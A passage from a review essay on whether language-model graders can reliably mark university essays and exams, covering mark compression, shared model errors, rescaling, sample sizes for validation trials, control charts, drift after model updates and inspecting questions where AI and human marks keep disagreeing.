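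- the method: mark the script directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first

Gemini was the most sensitive to these choices. Its root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks. Claude's ranged from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's from 8.8 to 9.5.

The full rubric helped none of the models and added 1.3 marks to Gemini's average error. The warning about bunching also helped none of them, and made Claude slightly less accurate. Giving the models the percentage of scripts in each class reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT.

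No prompt suited every model, and no model had the same best prompt at all three universities. Gemini did best overall without a rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. These comparisons between universities are fairly weak evidence, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, because they used only 27 scripts from Cambridge, 32 from Nottingham and 87 from Manchester Metropolitan. When 27 prompts are tested on 27 scripts, one may come out best by chance. A university that chooses a prompt using a few dozen of its own scripts has the same problem.

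Rubrics seem to help when they describe the answer to a particular question. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reviews earlier work by Morjaria and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4 mark 60 short answers by medical students in 2024. ChatGPT gave about 0.4 points too many on a five-point scale, but the difference disappeared when it had a rubric for the question. Degree rubrics are much vaguer, and Kay and colleagues suspect that language models cannot reliably separate "excellent" from "outstanding", while experienced markers have learned to.

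Another option is to show the model how people marked other essays. Kay and colleagues tried this, with and without the markers' feedback, and found small and inconsistent gains. The AI marks were still bunched together, even more than when the model marked each essay in a separate chat using only the rubric.

### Combining models and repeating the marking

Universities use second markers partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Averaging the marks of several AI graders could help for the same reason, but only if their errors are largely independent.

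In Corsi and colleagues' study, the three models' errors were not independent. All three marked below the human mark on 43.3% of scripts and above it on 20.1%, so they erred in the same direction on 63.4%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 18.8%, which is the product of the three models' shares of marks that were too low plus the product of their shares that were too high. Each model's root mean squared error was about 9.5 marks. Averaging their marks reduced it to 9.3, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen to about 6.

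Mistakes by human markers could explain some of this overlap. If a marker gives a script 10 marks too many, three accurate AI graders will all appear to mark it too low. The study has no second human mark, so it cannot separate such cases from mistakes that the models share. But the models clearly share at least one error, compression, and averaging their marks does not remove it.

The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the markers. This is a problem for systems like the one used for New York University's oral exam, where a person reviews an exam only if the models disagree, because models can agree on the wrong mark. Averaging the models' marks is still useful for reducing the risk of choosing the wrong model, since it did nearly as well as the best single model at every university.

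Repeating the marking does not reveal these errors either. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 scripts five times, with settings that keep random variation low. Claude gave the same degree class all five times on 98% of scripts, Gemini on 99% and GPT on 87%. In Kay and colleagues' study, repeated overall marks for the same essay typically varied by about 1.5 marks with GPT-4o and 2 with GPT-5.1 Instant. A program that gave every script 62 would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is no evidence that a mark is right. It still matters for fairness, because a student's mark should not depend on when the software runs.

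When asked to rate their confidence out of 100, the models each gave almost the same number every time, around 60 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini. Higher confidence never went with smaller errors, so a university could not use these ratings to decide which scripts a person should read.

### Coursework with two human markers

Studies with two human marks for each script offer a fairer comparison, because they show how closely people agree on the same work.

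Zacharis and Papadakis (2025), in *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, compared a generative AI system with two trained markers on 91 essays from teacher education courses at two Greek universities. The markers agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI's correlation was 0.41 with one marker and 0.28 with the other. It gave higher marks than both and used a narrower range.

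Kappa showed a much larger difference between the two markers. It was 0.37 between the AI and one marker but only 0.02 between the AI and the other. Zacharis and Papadakis see this as evidence that human marking lacks a common standard. That seems too strong, because the two markers agreed well with each other. Kappa can change sharply when small differences move marks into different categories, so the intraclass correlations are probably a better guide here.

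In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), two instructors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high marked 930 written answers from three courses, on prompt engineering, Photoshop and AI video production. Each answer received up to three points on each of five criteria. On the total out of 15, the intraclass correlation was 0.82 between the instructors, and 0.70 and 0.77 between the AI and each instructor. The instructors disagreed with each other more than the human markers in the Greek study did, and the gap between AI-human and human-human agreement was much smaller.

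On the criterion called "Quality", however, the instructors did not agree at all (their intraclass correlation was −0.04). The AI's marks had a correlation of 0.54 with the average of the instructors' marks. When two people apply a criterion in unrelated ways, their average has no clear meaning, so this figure does not show that the AI judged quality better than the instructors did. The university needs to rewrite the criterion before it can test any grader on it.

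Kim and colleagues also found the opposite of compression, with the AI marking weak answers relatively harshly and strong ones generously. Compression is common but not universal, so a university should check for both patterns. Overall agreement was good, but the AI's total could still differ from the instructors' average by about four points out of 15 in either direction. The agreement may also be slightly inflated, because the data include some students who submitted nothing and received zero.

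### Correcting marks afterwards

If an AI grader always makes the same error, a university could in principle correct its marks, most simply by adding a constant. Corsi and colleagues calculated a constant for each model from the 153 scripts they had set aside and applied it to the other 608. Claude improved the most, with an added 3.9 marks cutting its mean absolute error by about 0.7 marks. GPT's error fell by about 0.4 marks, and Gemini, which started with the least bias, did not reliably improve.

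Adding a constant to every AI mark does not correct compression, because it restores some of the marks that strong scripts lost but also raises the marks of weak scripts, which are already too high.

Stretching the AI marks around their average restores the missing Firsts and Thirds. Matching the human spread meant multiplying each script's distance from the average by 1.4 at Nottingham, 1.9 at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.1 at Cambridge. But stretching also enlarges individual errors. For the average of the three models, it raised the mean absolute error by 1.15 marks compared with adding a constant alone.

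The underlying problem is that the AI marks and human marks are only moderately correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, AI marks stretched to the full human spread have a mean squared error equal to the variance of the human marks. Giving every script the average mark would do just as well on that measure. The straight-line correction with the smallest squared error multiplies distances from the average by:

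best multiplier = correlation × (SD of human marks ÷ SD of AI marks)

For the average of Corsi and colleagues' three models, this is roughly 0.8, so the correction that minimises error would bunch the marks slightly more. Rescaling alone can reduce errors or produce a realistic number of Firsts, but it can't do both.

This also helps explain why Kim and colleagues had more success. They fitted a line for each course on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest, where the mean absolute error fell from 1.62 points to 1.22. Their AI marks were more spread out than the human ones, so the correction had to pull them together, which is much easier than recovering differences missing from the AI marks. The corrected marks were still unreliable near important boundaries. For answers within 1.5 points of a cut-off of 12 points, the AI mark and the instructors' average fell on the same side only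 69% of the time, up from 61% before the correction.

### Calculus and discrete mathematics

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, report some of the closest agreement between AI and human markers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, in spring 2025. The model first converted each handwritten answer into typed mathematics, then marked it against a reference solution. On the harder quizzes it used two rubrics, one strict about particular steps and one more flexible, and kept the higher mark.

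The researchers compared 3,945 AI marks with those of teaching assistants and found that the AI marks were 0.40 points lower on average. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of the AI marks were within one point of the teaching assistant's. Agreement appears closer than in the essay results, but the sample questions in the paper are worth only three or four points, so a one-point gap can be a third of the marks available.

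Reviewers also checked 3,851 of the AI's evaluations and judged 80% fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. Some reviewers were still at school, and seeing the AI's marks first may have made them more lenient. Handwriting caused many of the errors, and about 12% of the typed versions of handwritten answers had problems serious enough to affect marking. The comparison also leaves out quizzes that the software failed to process, which a university using the system would still have to mark.

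Agreement was much weaker on a mathematics exam with longer answers. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six AI systems on 28 scripts from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The systems included ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all newer than the models Corsi and colleagues used.

With a strict prompt, the systems' exam totals differed from the human markers' totals by 12 to 18 points on average. A second prompt, which asked for more generous partial credit, reduced the difference to between 8 and 14 points. Even 8 points is large, because the human totals covered a range of only about 30. The researchers wrote the generous prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, and tested it on the same exam, so it may work less well on another.

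The generous prompt also did not always improve the ranking of students. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the average error from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, that fall in correlation could easily be due to chance. The reduction in error is clearer, because it appeared in all six systems. The human markers evidently gave more credit for incomplete reasoning than the strict prompt allowed.

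These results suggest that agreement depends less on an answer's subject than on how much of the judgement a marker can write down in advance. A short calculus question has a known answer and a few expected steps, so the rubric can give each step a point. A proof can go wrong in many ways, so someone has to decide what a half-correct argument is worth. Even two good essays may have little in common, so the rubric mostly describes degrees of quality. But the studies use different scales and statistics, so their figures do not show exactly how much harder essays are to mark.

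### Stronger models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since Corsi and colleagues ran their test. The mathematics exam gives little reason to assume that a newer model will agree closely with markers, but results on school essays are more encouraging. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) uses answers from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually take at 16. Two examiners marked each answer. On English essays, the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other.

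However, the English results cover only eight questions, and school essays written to a national mark scheme are very different from final-year coursework. Larger and more expensive models did not mark these essays more consistently, though they differed in harshness. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the most neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. Paying for a stronger model may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

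### What a university can infer from another university's results

A good result at one university is not enough to justify using an AI grader at another. With the same prompt design and in the same subject, GPT-5.4 had a QWK of 0.61 at Cambridge but 0.28 at Manchester Metropolitan. The best model, the best prompt and the size of any correction could also differ between universities.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that validation elsewhere does not justify using an AI grader locally, and want universities to repeat their own tests whenever the model changes. The University of Cambridge's earlier report on the project also recommends local evaluation. Poor results are no more transferable than good ones, so the low agreement at Manchester Metropolitan does not prove that a newer model would fail there, or that GPT-5.4 would fail on short answers with a detailed rubric.

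Other universities' results are more useful for deciding what to look for. AI marks have bunched towards the middle of the scale often enough that a university should expect this on essays and include plenty of very weak and very strong scripts in its own test. It should not treat agreement between models, or identical marks on repeated runs, as evidence of accuracy. It also needs two independent human marks for at least some of the scripts, so that it can compare AI-human agreement with agreement between human markers.

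## What should be tested before an AI grader is used, and how often afterwards?

Because good results elsewhere don't transfer reliably, a university has to test an AI grader on its own students' work and keep testing it while it is in use. Under the University of Utah's *Guidelines for Responsible Use of AI in Grading*, instructors compare AI and human marking on a small, representative sample before using AI to mark in a course. They look at the spread of marks, the fit with the rubric and the borderline cases, and adjust the prompt if necessary. During the semester, they spot-check the marking and keep a brief record. They must also review the AI's output before any grade becomes final.

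The guidelines don't specify a sample size, pass criteria or an interval between checks, so an instructor who compares 10 scripts and one who compares 200 would both be following the policy.

### Designing the trial

Suppose a department wants an AI grader to propose marks for a final-year essay that 240 students write each year. The department should first specify in writing which essay the grader will mark, for which students, and whether a person will read every script before confirming the mark. A trial of proposed marks would not justify releasing marks that nobody has checked.

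The department then draws a sample from earlier essays. A purely random sample would contain too few very weak and very strong scripts, where AI graders tend to make their largest errors. If 5% of essays get below 50, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them. It is better to take at least 20 from each band of marks, as far as past years can supply them, and then weight the results to match the module:

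overall bias = sum of (band's share of the module × average AI error in that band)

The overall bias depends on how many scripts fall in each band. Using the average errors from the study of three British universities, it would be −0.6 if the five bands had equal numbers of scripts. It would be −2.0 in a module with 5% of scripts below 50, 25% in the 50s, 30% from 60 to 64, 25% from 65 to 69 and 15% Firsts.

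The sample should also include enough students from each group the university wants to compare. Utah requires instructors to remove names, student numbers and small cohort labels before any AI system processes the work, so someone has to keep a separate key that links the marks to the groups.

Two markers should then mark each script without seeing the AI's mark or each other's. Utah's guidelines don't mention this safeguard against anchoring. To save money, the department can use the original mark as one of the two, as long as the marker gave it before the AI grader ran. But if the department chose scripts by their original marks, it should use the new marks to measure the error in each band, because the original marks partly reflect luck.

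Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made this correction when testing language models on four sets of English-language school essays, where each essay had two human marks. He sorted the essays by one person's marks and measured the AI's error against the other's. The compression remained in two sets, was absent from the third and was reversed in the fourth.

The department should agree the pass criteria before anyone sees the results. These might include a minimum level of agreement, a bias of no more than two marks overall and four in any band, and no more than 2% of marks badly wrong. If the department adjusts the prompt during the trial, as Utah's guidelines allow, it should run the final test on scripts it didn't use to make those adjustments.

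A few doctored scripts are also worth including. Williamson describes tests with repeated paragraphs, shuffled words and off-topic essays, some of which earlier neural systems marked too highly. She also points out that, without further evidence, nobody can tell whether an AI grader based its mark on only the first half of an answer. A department can check this by replacing the second half of a good essay with nonsense and seeing whether the mark drops.

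Published model essays are a poor choice for the trial because they may be in the language model's training data. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could sometimes name the first author of a published conference paper from its title alone. The model gave a name for 27 papers and was right every time.

Finally, the department records what it tested. Utah asks for the tool, the kind of assistance, the method of validation and any known limitations. To repeat the trial, a university also needs the exact model version, the full prompt, the rubric, the settings and the marks. It should record the software that runs the model too, because the instructions in that software can affect the results. When Guo replaced the standing instructions in the program that ran Claude Opus 4.6, the share of papers the model rated as acceptable fell from 82% to 57%.

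### How many scripts are enough?

The size of the sample determines how precisely the department can measure bias. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of scripts)

If the differences between AI and human marks have a standard deviation of 7, a sample of 60 scripts is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.8 marks. If the measured bias is 0.5, the true bias could easily be anywhere from −1.3 to +2.3, so the sample is too small to confirm that the grader meets a two-mark limit. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many scripts.

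Rare, serious errors are harder to find. Suppose 2% of the AI's marks are badly wrong, meaning that any competent marker would reject them. The chance that a random sample contains at least one is:

chance of including a bad mark = 1 − 0.98^(number of scripts)

| Scripts in a random sample | Margin of error for bias | Chance of including at least one badly wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±2.5 marks | 45% |
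| 60 | ±1.8 marks | 70% |
| 149 | ±1.1 marks | 95% |
| 200 | ±1.0 mark | 98% |

If a check of 30 scripts finds no badly wrong marks, that is only weak evidence that an AI grader is reliable. Even if 9.5% of all its marks were badly wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them 5% of the time.

A random sample is slightly more likely to include a badly wrong mark when it covers a large part of a small module. For a module of 240 essays, Westminster's moderation sample is 36. If five of the 240 essays have badly wrong marks, a random sample of that size has a 56% chance of including at least one of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the department would have to check 108 essays. These figures also assume that the checker recognises a bad mark.

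Testing for fairness between groups also requires large samples. The stricter of the common limits for a group difference is 0.10 standard deviations, which is one mark if human marks have a standard deviation of 10. Measuring the average difference between AI and human marks for one group to within a mark takes about 190 scripts from that group, more than most modules can supply. A university could pool several modules that use the same AI grader for similar work, although pooling may hide a problem in one of them.

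### A rule that allows one disagreement in 15

Mikhelson (2026), in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, describes a much smaller test. He built a platform at Northwestern University on which an AI examiner questions students in a typed conversation and grades each answer on a five-level scale. The instructor first marks the 20 answers the AI identifies as most ambiguous, and these become examples for the AI. The AI then marks 15 other answers chosen at random, and the instructor clicks "Agree" or "Disagree" for each one. If there is at most one disagreement, the AI marks the whole class; otherwise, the disputed answers are added to the examples and the process starts again.

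Mikhelson says that passing means strong alignment is "mathematically proven", but 15 answers are too few to prove it. If d is the true rate of disagreement, the chance of passing is:

chance of passing = (1 − d)^15 + 15 × d × (1 − d)^14

The table compares his rule with one that uses 60 answers and allows six disagreements.

| True rate of disagreement | Passes with at most 1 in 15 | Passes with at most 6 in 60 |
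|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 4% | under 1% |

So a grader that gets 10% of answers wrong in the instructor's view will pass more often than not, while a good one that gets 5% wrong will fail about one time in six. The larger test is better at passing good graders and failing bad ones. It still passes most graders with a 10% error rate because its limit of six disagreements in 60 answers is also 10%, so a university that considers 10% too high has to allow fewer disagreements.

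Repeating the test until the AI passes makes the rule weaker still. If the new examples don't improve the marking, a grader with a 20% rate has a 42% chance of passing within three attempts. The examples may well help, but a pass could result from either real improvement or luck. The instructor also sees the AI's mark before judging the answer, which probably reduces disagreements.

Mikhelson follows this test with a review in which the instructor checks the transcripts and can override any mark. After an override, the system re-marks the whole class with the correction as a new example. The 15 answers are a reasonable quick check for obvious failure before that review, but they would not justify releasing marks without it.

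### Why a grader that passed needs testing again

A trial tests only one version of an AI grader, and suppliers often replace their models. Guo counts five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Williamson cites researchers who warn that suppliers may change a model without notice.

Switching to a newer model can change marks considerably. Sunkavalli had models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. He compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in all five, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest change was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the average by the equivalent of 13 marks out of 100. If a university had made that switch in the middle of a year, its students would have appeared to get much worse.

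Guo found something similar in reviews of research papers submitted to a conference. On 183 identical papers, the share that Claude rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. Between two Gemini models, it fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap. In a further comparison of the two Opus versions on 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73 even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A university that monitored only rank correlation could therefore miss a change that moved many students across a pass mark.

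### The reference set

The easiest way to detect such a change is to keep a reference set, a fixed collection of scripts with agreed human marks, and have the AI grader mark it again at intervals. Once the set exists, this takes almost no staff time. It also requires fewer scripts than comparing different samples would, because each script's new mark is compared with its earlier one, so differences in quality between scripts cancel out.

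In Sunkavalli's tests, marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the AI grader detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Comparing average marks worked better than comparing agreement, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). With 20 essays, a check based on QWK detected the 133-point change 77% of the time.

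An average can stay the same while individual marks move in both directions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems in general, offers a simple remedy, which is to count how often the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same case. For marking, this could be the share of scripts that change degree class:

class changes = scripts placed in a different class ÷ all scripts in the set

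*RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as a fixed set. A department that still has access to the old version can do this cheaply by having both versions mark the current term's scripts. People then read the scripts where the marks differ most, since a large difference doesn't by itself mean the new version is worse. They also read a few where the marks agree, because both versions may be wrong.

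The reference set should contain scripts from every mark band, and nobody should use it to adjust the grader's prompt. The department also has to replace scripts when the question or the rubric changes.

### Fresh samples and control charts

Each term, human markers need to grade a fresh random sample of current scripts without seeing the AI's marks, because a reference set can't show how well the AI grader handles new work. Utah's spot-checks come closest to this, but their value depends on how many scripts are checked. If 2% of all marks are badly wrong, a random sample of ten scripts will include a badly wrong mark only 18% of the time.

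The results also vary by chance, so the department needs a rule for when to act. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the common industry practice of repeating a standard significance test every time a new result arrives. This practice led to false alarms in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed. Testing less often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

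A control chart is a simple way to reduce this risk. The department plots the average gap between AI and human marks at each check, using the gap from the original trial as the centre line, and draws warning limits two standard errors either side of that line and stopping limits at three. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, explain how to use such charts with an automated system that marks spoken English.

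Suppose the trial found a bias of −1.0 and each termly sample has 49 scripts. With a standard deviation of 7, the standard error is 7 ÷ √49, or 1.0 mark.

| Average AI mark minus human mark | Action |
|---|---|
| −3.0 to +1.0 | Continue |
| Between −4.0 and −3.0, or between +1.0 and +2.0 | Warning: mark a second sample before releasing marks |
| Below −4.0 or above +2.0 | Stop using the AI grader and investigate |

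The stopping limits would produce a false alarm in only about 3% of years even with monthly checks. (The trial's own estimate is uncertain too, so strictly the limits should be a little wider.)

Reducing false alarms also makes real changes slower to detect. If the AI grader becomes two marks harsher, a sample of 49 has only a 16% chance of crossing the stopping limit at any one check. With three checks a year, detection would take about two years on average, although half of the samples would cross a warning limit. A sample of 196 would cross its narrower stopping limit 84% of the time, but it would require re-marking most of a 240-student module. The reference set is therefore better for detecting changes in the AI grader, and the fresh samples are mainly for finding problems that don't show up in old scripts.

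The department also needs to chart bias separately for the top and bottom of the mark range, because overall bias may not change when compression gets worse. It may have to combine several terms to get enough scripts for each chart.

### AI drift or marker drift?

The gap between AI and human marks may change because the human markers have started marking differently. Wang and von Davier (2014) therefore argue, in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, that both AI and human marking need consistent monitoring.

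The reference set helps to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the students' work. Its scripts and agreed marks are fixed, so if the AI grader starts marking them differently, the grader must have changed. Li used this principle to monitor an AI system that scored the output of other AI systems. His method detected a change of model in all 60 test runs and never misclassified it as a change in the work being scored.

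The university can check its human markers by mixing reference scripts into their ordinary marking. Testing organisations already do this with scripts that experts have marked, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. This works only if the old scripts don't stand out from the new ones, so both must answer the same question or very similar ones.

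| AI marks on the reference set | Human marks on the reference set | Likely cause of a changed gap on new scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The AI grader has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The markers have changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The new scripts are different |
| Changed | Changed | Both have changed |

If the human markers and the AI grader drift in the same direction by the same amount, the gap between their marks on new scripts won't change, and the drift will show only on the reference set. If the gap changes but neither has drifted, possible causes include a new question, a different group of students, or students who have learned what the AI grader rewards.

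When old scripts are re-marked, their average mark can change even if the new markers are just as strict as the original ones. Suppose a module averages 62, two markers' marks correlate at 0.70, and the department chooses equal numbers of scripts with original marks of 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75. The original average of these scripts is 55, but a second set of equally strict markers would give them about 57.1, because some of the very low marks were partly bad luck. Someone who compared only the two averages would wrongly conclude that markers had become 2.1 marks more generous.

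Donoghue and Sgammato recommend grouping scripts by their original mark and, within each group, comparing the new marks with second marks given at the time of the original marking. A university can do this only if some scripts were double-marked at the start. Comparing two versions of an AI grader avoids this selection bias if the scripts were chosen by their human marks, since neither version's marks influenced the choice.

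### When to test again

Regular checks should follow the marking calendar. The AI grader can mark the reference set again just before each marking period, while there is still time to find people to do the marking, and human markers can mark the fresh sample before the university releases any marks. Some events call for a new test outside this schedule.

| Event | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or surrounding software | The AI grader marks the reference set and a batch of current scripts |
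| New rubric | People re-mark the reference set under the new rubric, then the AI grader marks it |
| New question or type of work | A new trial on that work |
| New cohort, such as the first intake from another campus | A fresh sample that includes enough of the new students |
| Move from feedback to marks | A full trial and renewed academic approval |

If the marks on the reference set change after an update, the university can keep the old version, reject the new one or recalibrate it. Sunkavalli found that adjusting each version against 100 essays with human marks removed almost all of the 133-point drop, on average. This corrected the general level of the marks but not the model's errors on individual essays, so the new version would still have to meet the original pass criteria.

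An annual review alone is too slow. Albany State University's policy is to review its AI tools every year, and also immediately after any significant change in AI technology or capabilities. This is better, as long as someone is responsible for noticing changes and the policy defines which ones are significant.

### Renewed approval and its cost

When an update changes what an AI grader is used for, a new test can show whether the marks are still accurate, but someone also has to decide whether the new use is acceptable. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University in Australia argues this in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026). He imagines a university that approves a tool to help lecturers draft feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already suggested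 the mark and the reasons for it.

Poudyal thinks a feedback tool needs new approval before it influences grades, because feedback helps students learn, while grades record achievement and often decide whether students can progress. A supplier's evidence that the new version performs better doesn't settle whether the university should use it for this purpose. He would also require a review when a tool's role in misconduct decisions changes, or when human intervention is moved to after the system has produced its results. The academics responsible for assessment would decide, using evidence from technical and procurement staff about what has changed. Universities would need these reviews for academic reasons even where the law did not require them.

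The obvious objection to this testing is cost. Williamson cites researchers who recommend checking an AI grader on every exam but admit that the human marking required is a major hurdle. She also reports a warning from ETS researchers that validation may make an off-the-shelf language model less cost-effective than people hope. Cost is a particular problem for universities because their modules are small. Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer (2017) note that most quality-control procedures have been for large testing programmes. Those programmes can spread the expense over many more candidates.

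A department that repeated the full trial after every update could easily spend more time on testing than the AI grader saved. If an essay takes roughly 20 minutes to mark, marking all 240 once takes 80 hours. A trial with 200 scripts and two new human marks for each takes 133 hours, or 67 if the original marks can serve as one of the two. Each termly sample of 49 adds about 16 hours.

This is a strong objection to repeating everything, but a weaker one to Poudyal's proposal, which requires renewed approval only for updates that materially change a tool's purpose, its influence on assessment or human oversight. Most updates would need only a test on the reference set and a comparison of the two versions, with more human marking if the results changed. For a small module with a new question every year, though, even the minimum testing may take more work than the grader saves, in which case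 the department would do better to keep marking by hand.

A university can test less often by staying with an old version, but only while the supplier keeps it available. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became inaccessible partway through his study. McIntosh, in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, describes a more abrupt case from June 2026, when Anthropic had to take its new Fable model offline within days of release after the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to it. A university that relies on an AI grader during a marking period therefore needs a fallback, either markers with time set aside or a second AI grader that has already passed the same trial.

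## What should be done about questions on which the AI and the markers keep disagreeing?

An AI grader can pass its trial and every later check on whole scripts and still mark one question badly. A disagreement that recurs on the same question, criterion or kind of answer is a persistent discrepancy, and running the same marking again will only repeat it. The department first has to find such questions, because the overall figures rarely show them.

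### How a good total can hide a bad question

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Rayed AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a handwritten midterm from the computer graphics course he teaches at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. He marked 20 of the papers himself before seeing the AI's marks. His totals and Claude's, out of 20, correlated at 0.97 and differed by 0.85 marks on average. But on two one-mark parts about refresh rate and frame rate, agreement measured by weighted kappa was only 0.26 and 0.15. These parts asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice, and Claude tended to give credit to answers that defined hertz and frames per second without addressing the advice.

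A student's total mostly reflects how strong they are across the whole exam, and errors on different questions partly cancel out. If an AI grader gives, on average, 0.6 marks too few on one five-mark question in an exam worth 100, the average total falls by 0.6. A check of totals could easily miss that, even with 200 scripts.

A low kappa doesn't prove that a question is badly marked, though. In another part of AlGhamdi's exam, the AI and human marks matched exactly on 55% of answers, the same as in the first of the two weak parts, and the average gap was similar, yet kappa was 0.62. Kappa falls when most answers get similar marks, which may partly explain why the weak parts stood out. It is safer to look at the gaps between marks as well as kappa.

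### Testing one question at a time

The simplest test is whether the average gap between the AI's and the human's marks on a question is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the AI grader and a human marker have both marked 60 randomly chosen answers to a question. The AI's marks are 0.6 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2 ÷ √60, or 0.155, so the gap is nearly four standard errors from zero. If the two were equally strict, a gap this large would occur about three times in 10,000. The true gap is probably between 0.3 and 0.9 marks.

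Testing many questions produces false alarms. If an exam has 40 questions and the AI grader marks all of them soundly, a test at the 5% level will still flag two on average. The department could divide the 5% by 40. With 60 answers, it would then act only on gaps of about 3.4 standard errors or more. The question in the example would still fail, but the test would detect a true gap of 0.3 marks only about 7% of the time, compared with about half the time at the 5% level. A better option is to keep the 5% level and have people mark a fresh sample for each question that fails. If the department acts only on questions that fail again, the expected number of false alarms falls from two to 0.1.

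In a very large exam, even a trivial average gap between the AI's marks and the markers' will be statistically significant. With 2,000 answers, a gap of 0.06 marks is more than two standard errors from zero, so the department should decide beforehand how big a gap is worth acting on.

Errors in both directions also cancel out in the average. Dias, Breazeal and Rogers (2026), in *A Multimodal, Uncertainty-Aware, and Transparent AI Grading Tool*, compared AI marks with the average of two human marks on 95 data science assignments. On the 35 programming assignments, the median gap was close to zero, but 19 of the AI's marks were at least 10% away from the human average. They recommend accepting the AI's programming marks automatically, which seems rash. A department should therefore also count the large gaps on each question and, where the rubric has separate criteria, test each one.

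### Finding the cause

Two people should inspect a question that fails: the person who set it, who knows what it was meant to test, and an experienced marker who has not marked these answers. To avoid anchoring, they should first see the answers without either mark. One way to organise the inspection is:

1. A colleague picks about 20 answers with large gaps and 10 on which the AI grader and the marker agreed, removes all marks and comments, and shuffles them. The second group can reveal mistakes that both made.
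2. Each inspector marks every answer from the original script and writes down a brief reason.
3. The inspectors compare their marks with each other.
4. The colleague then shows them the AI's mark and comments, the original human mark, and any text the software extracted from handwriting.
5. The inspectors record a cause for each gap and look for one that recurs.

| Cause | Typical sign | First response |
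|---|---|---|
| AI error | The inspectors agree with the marker | Revise the instructions, or stop using AI on the question |
| Marker error | The inspectors agree with the AI grader | Check the same marker's other answers to the question |
| Ambiguous rubric | The inspectors disagree, and both readings are defensible | Settle the reading and re-mark every answer |
| Faulty question or answer key | Strong students understand the question differently, or the key is wrong | Correct the key, or decide whether the question should count |
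| Unreadable input | The extracted text differs from the page | Have people mark the affected answers |
| Valid unexpected answer | The answer is right but the rubric does not allow for it | Add it to the rubric and find every similar answer |

When a rubric is ambiguous, AI graders may all interpret it the same way, which can make a marker who reads it differently look mistaken. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one, and both sides had a coherent reading. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, but their agreement does not show that the third examiner was wrong.

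A faulty answer key can also mislead an AI grader. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave language models false solutions to physics questions. The models' marks moved further from the human marks because the models followed those solutions. Their ranking of the answers was preserved, so checking only rank correlation might miss a wrong key. Older AI models wrote the answers in this test, so the effect on students' work may differ.

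AI graders can also misjudge valid but unexpected answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams. In several cases, the model treated an answer as wrong because the model overlooked an intermediate value that the student was allowed to use. Sapkota and Murshed point out that human markers revise a rubric when unexpected answers appear. An AI grader that marks each script separately with a fixed rubric cannot do this.

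### What inspections of real exams found

AlGhamdi compared his marks with Claude's item by item. On the 20 papers, 116 of 440 items differed by at least half a mark. He left most of these alone and listed 19 adjustments:

- He raised eight of his own marks to match Claude's, all for partly correct answers.
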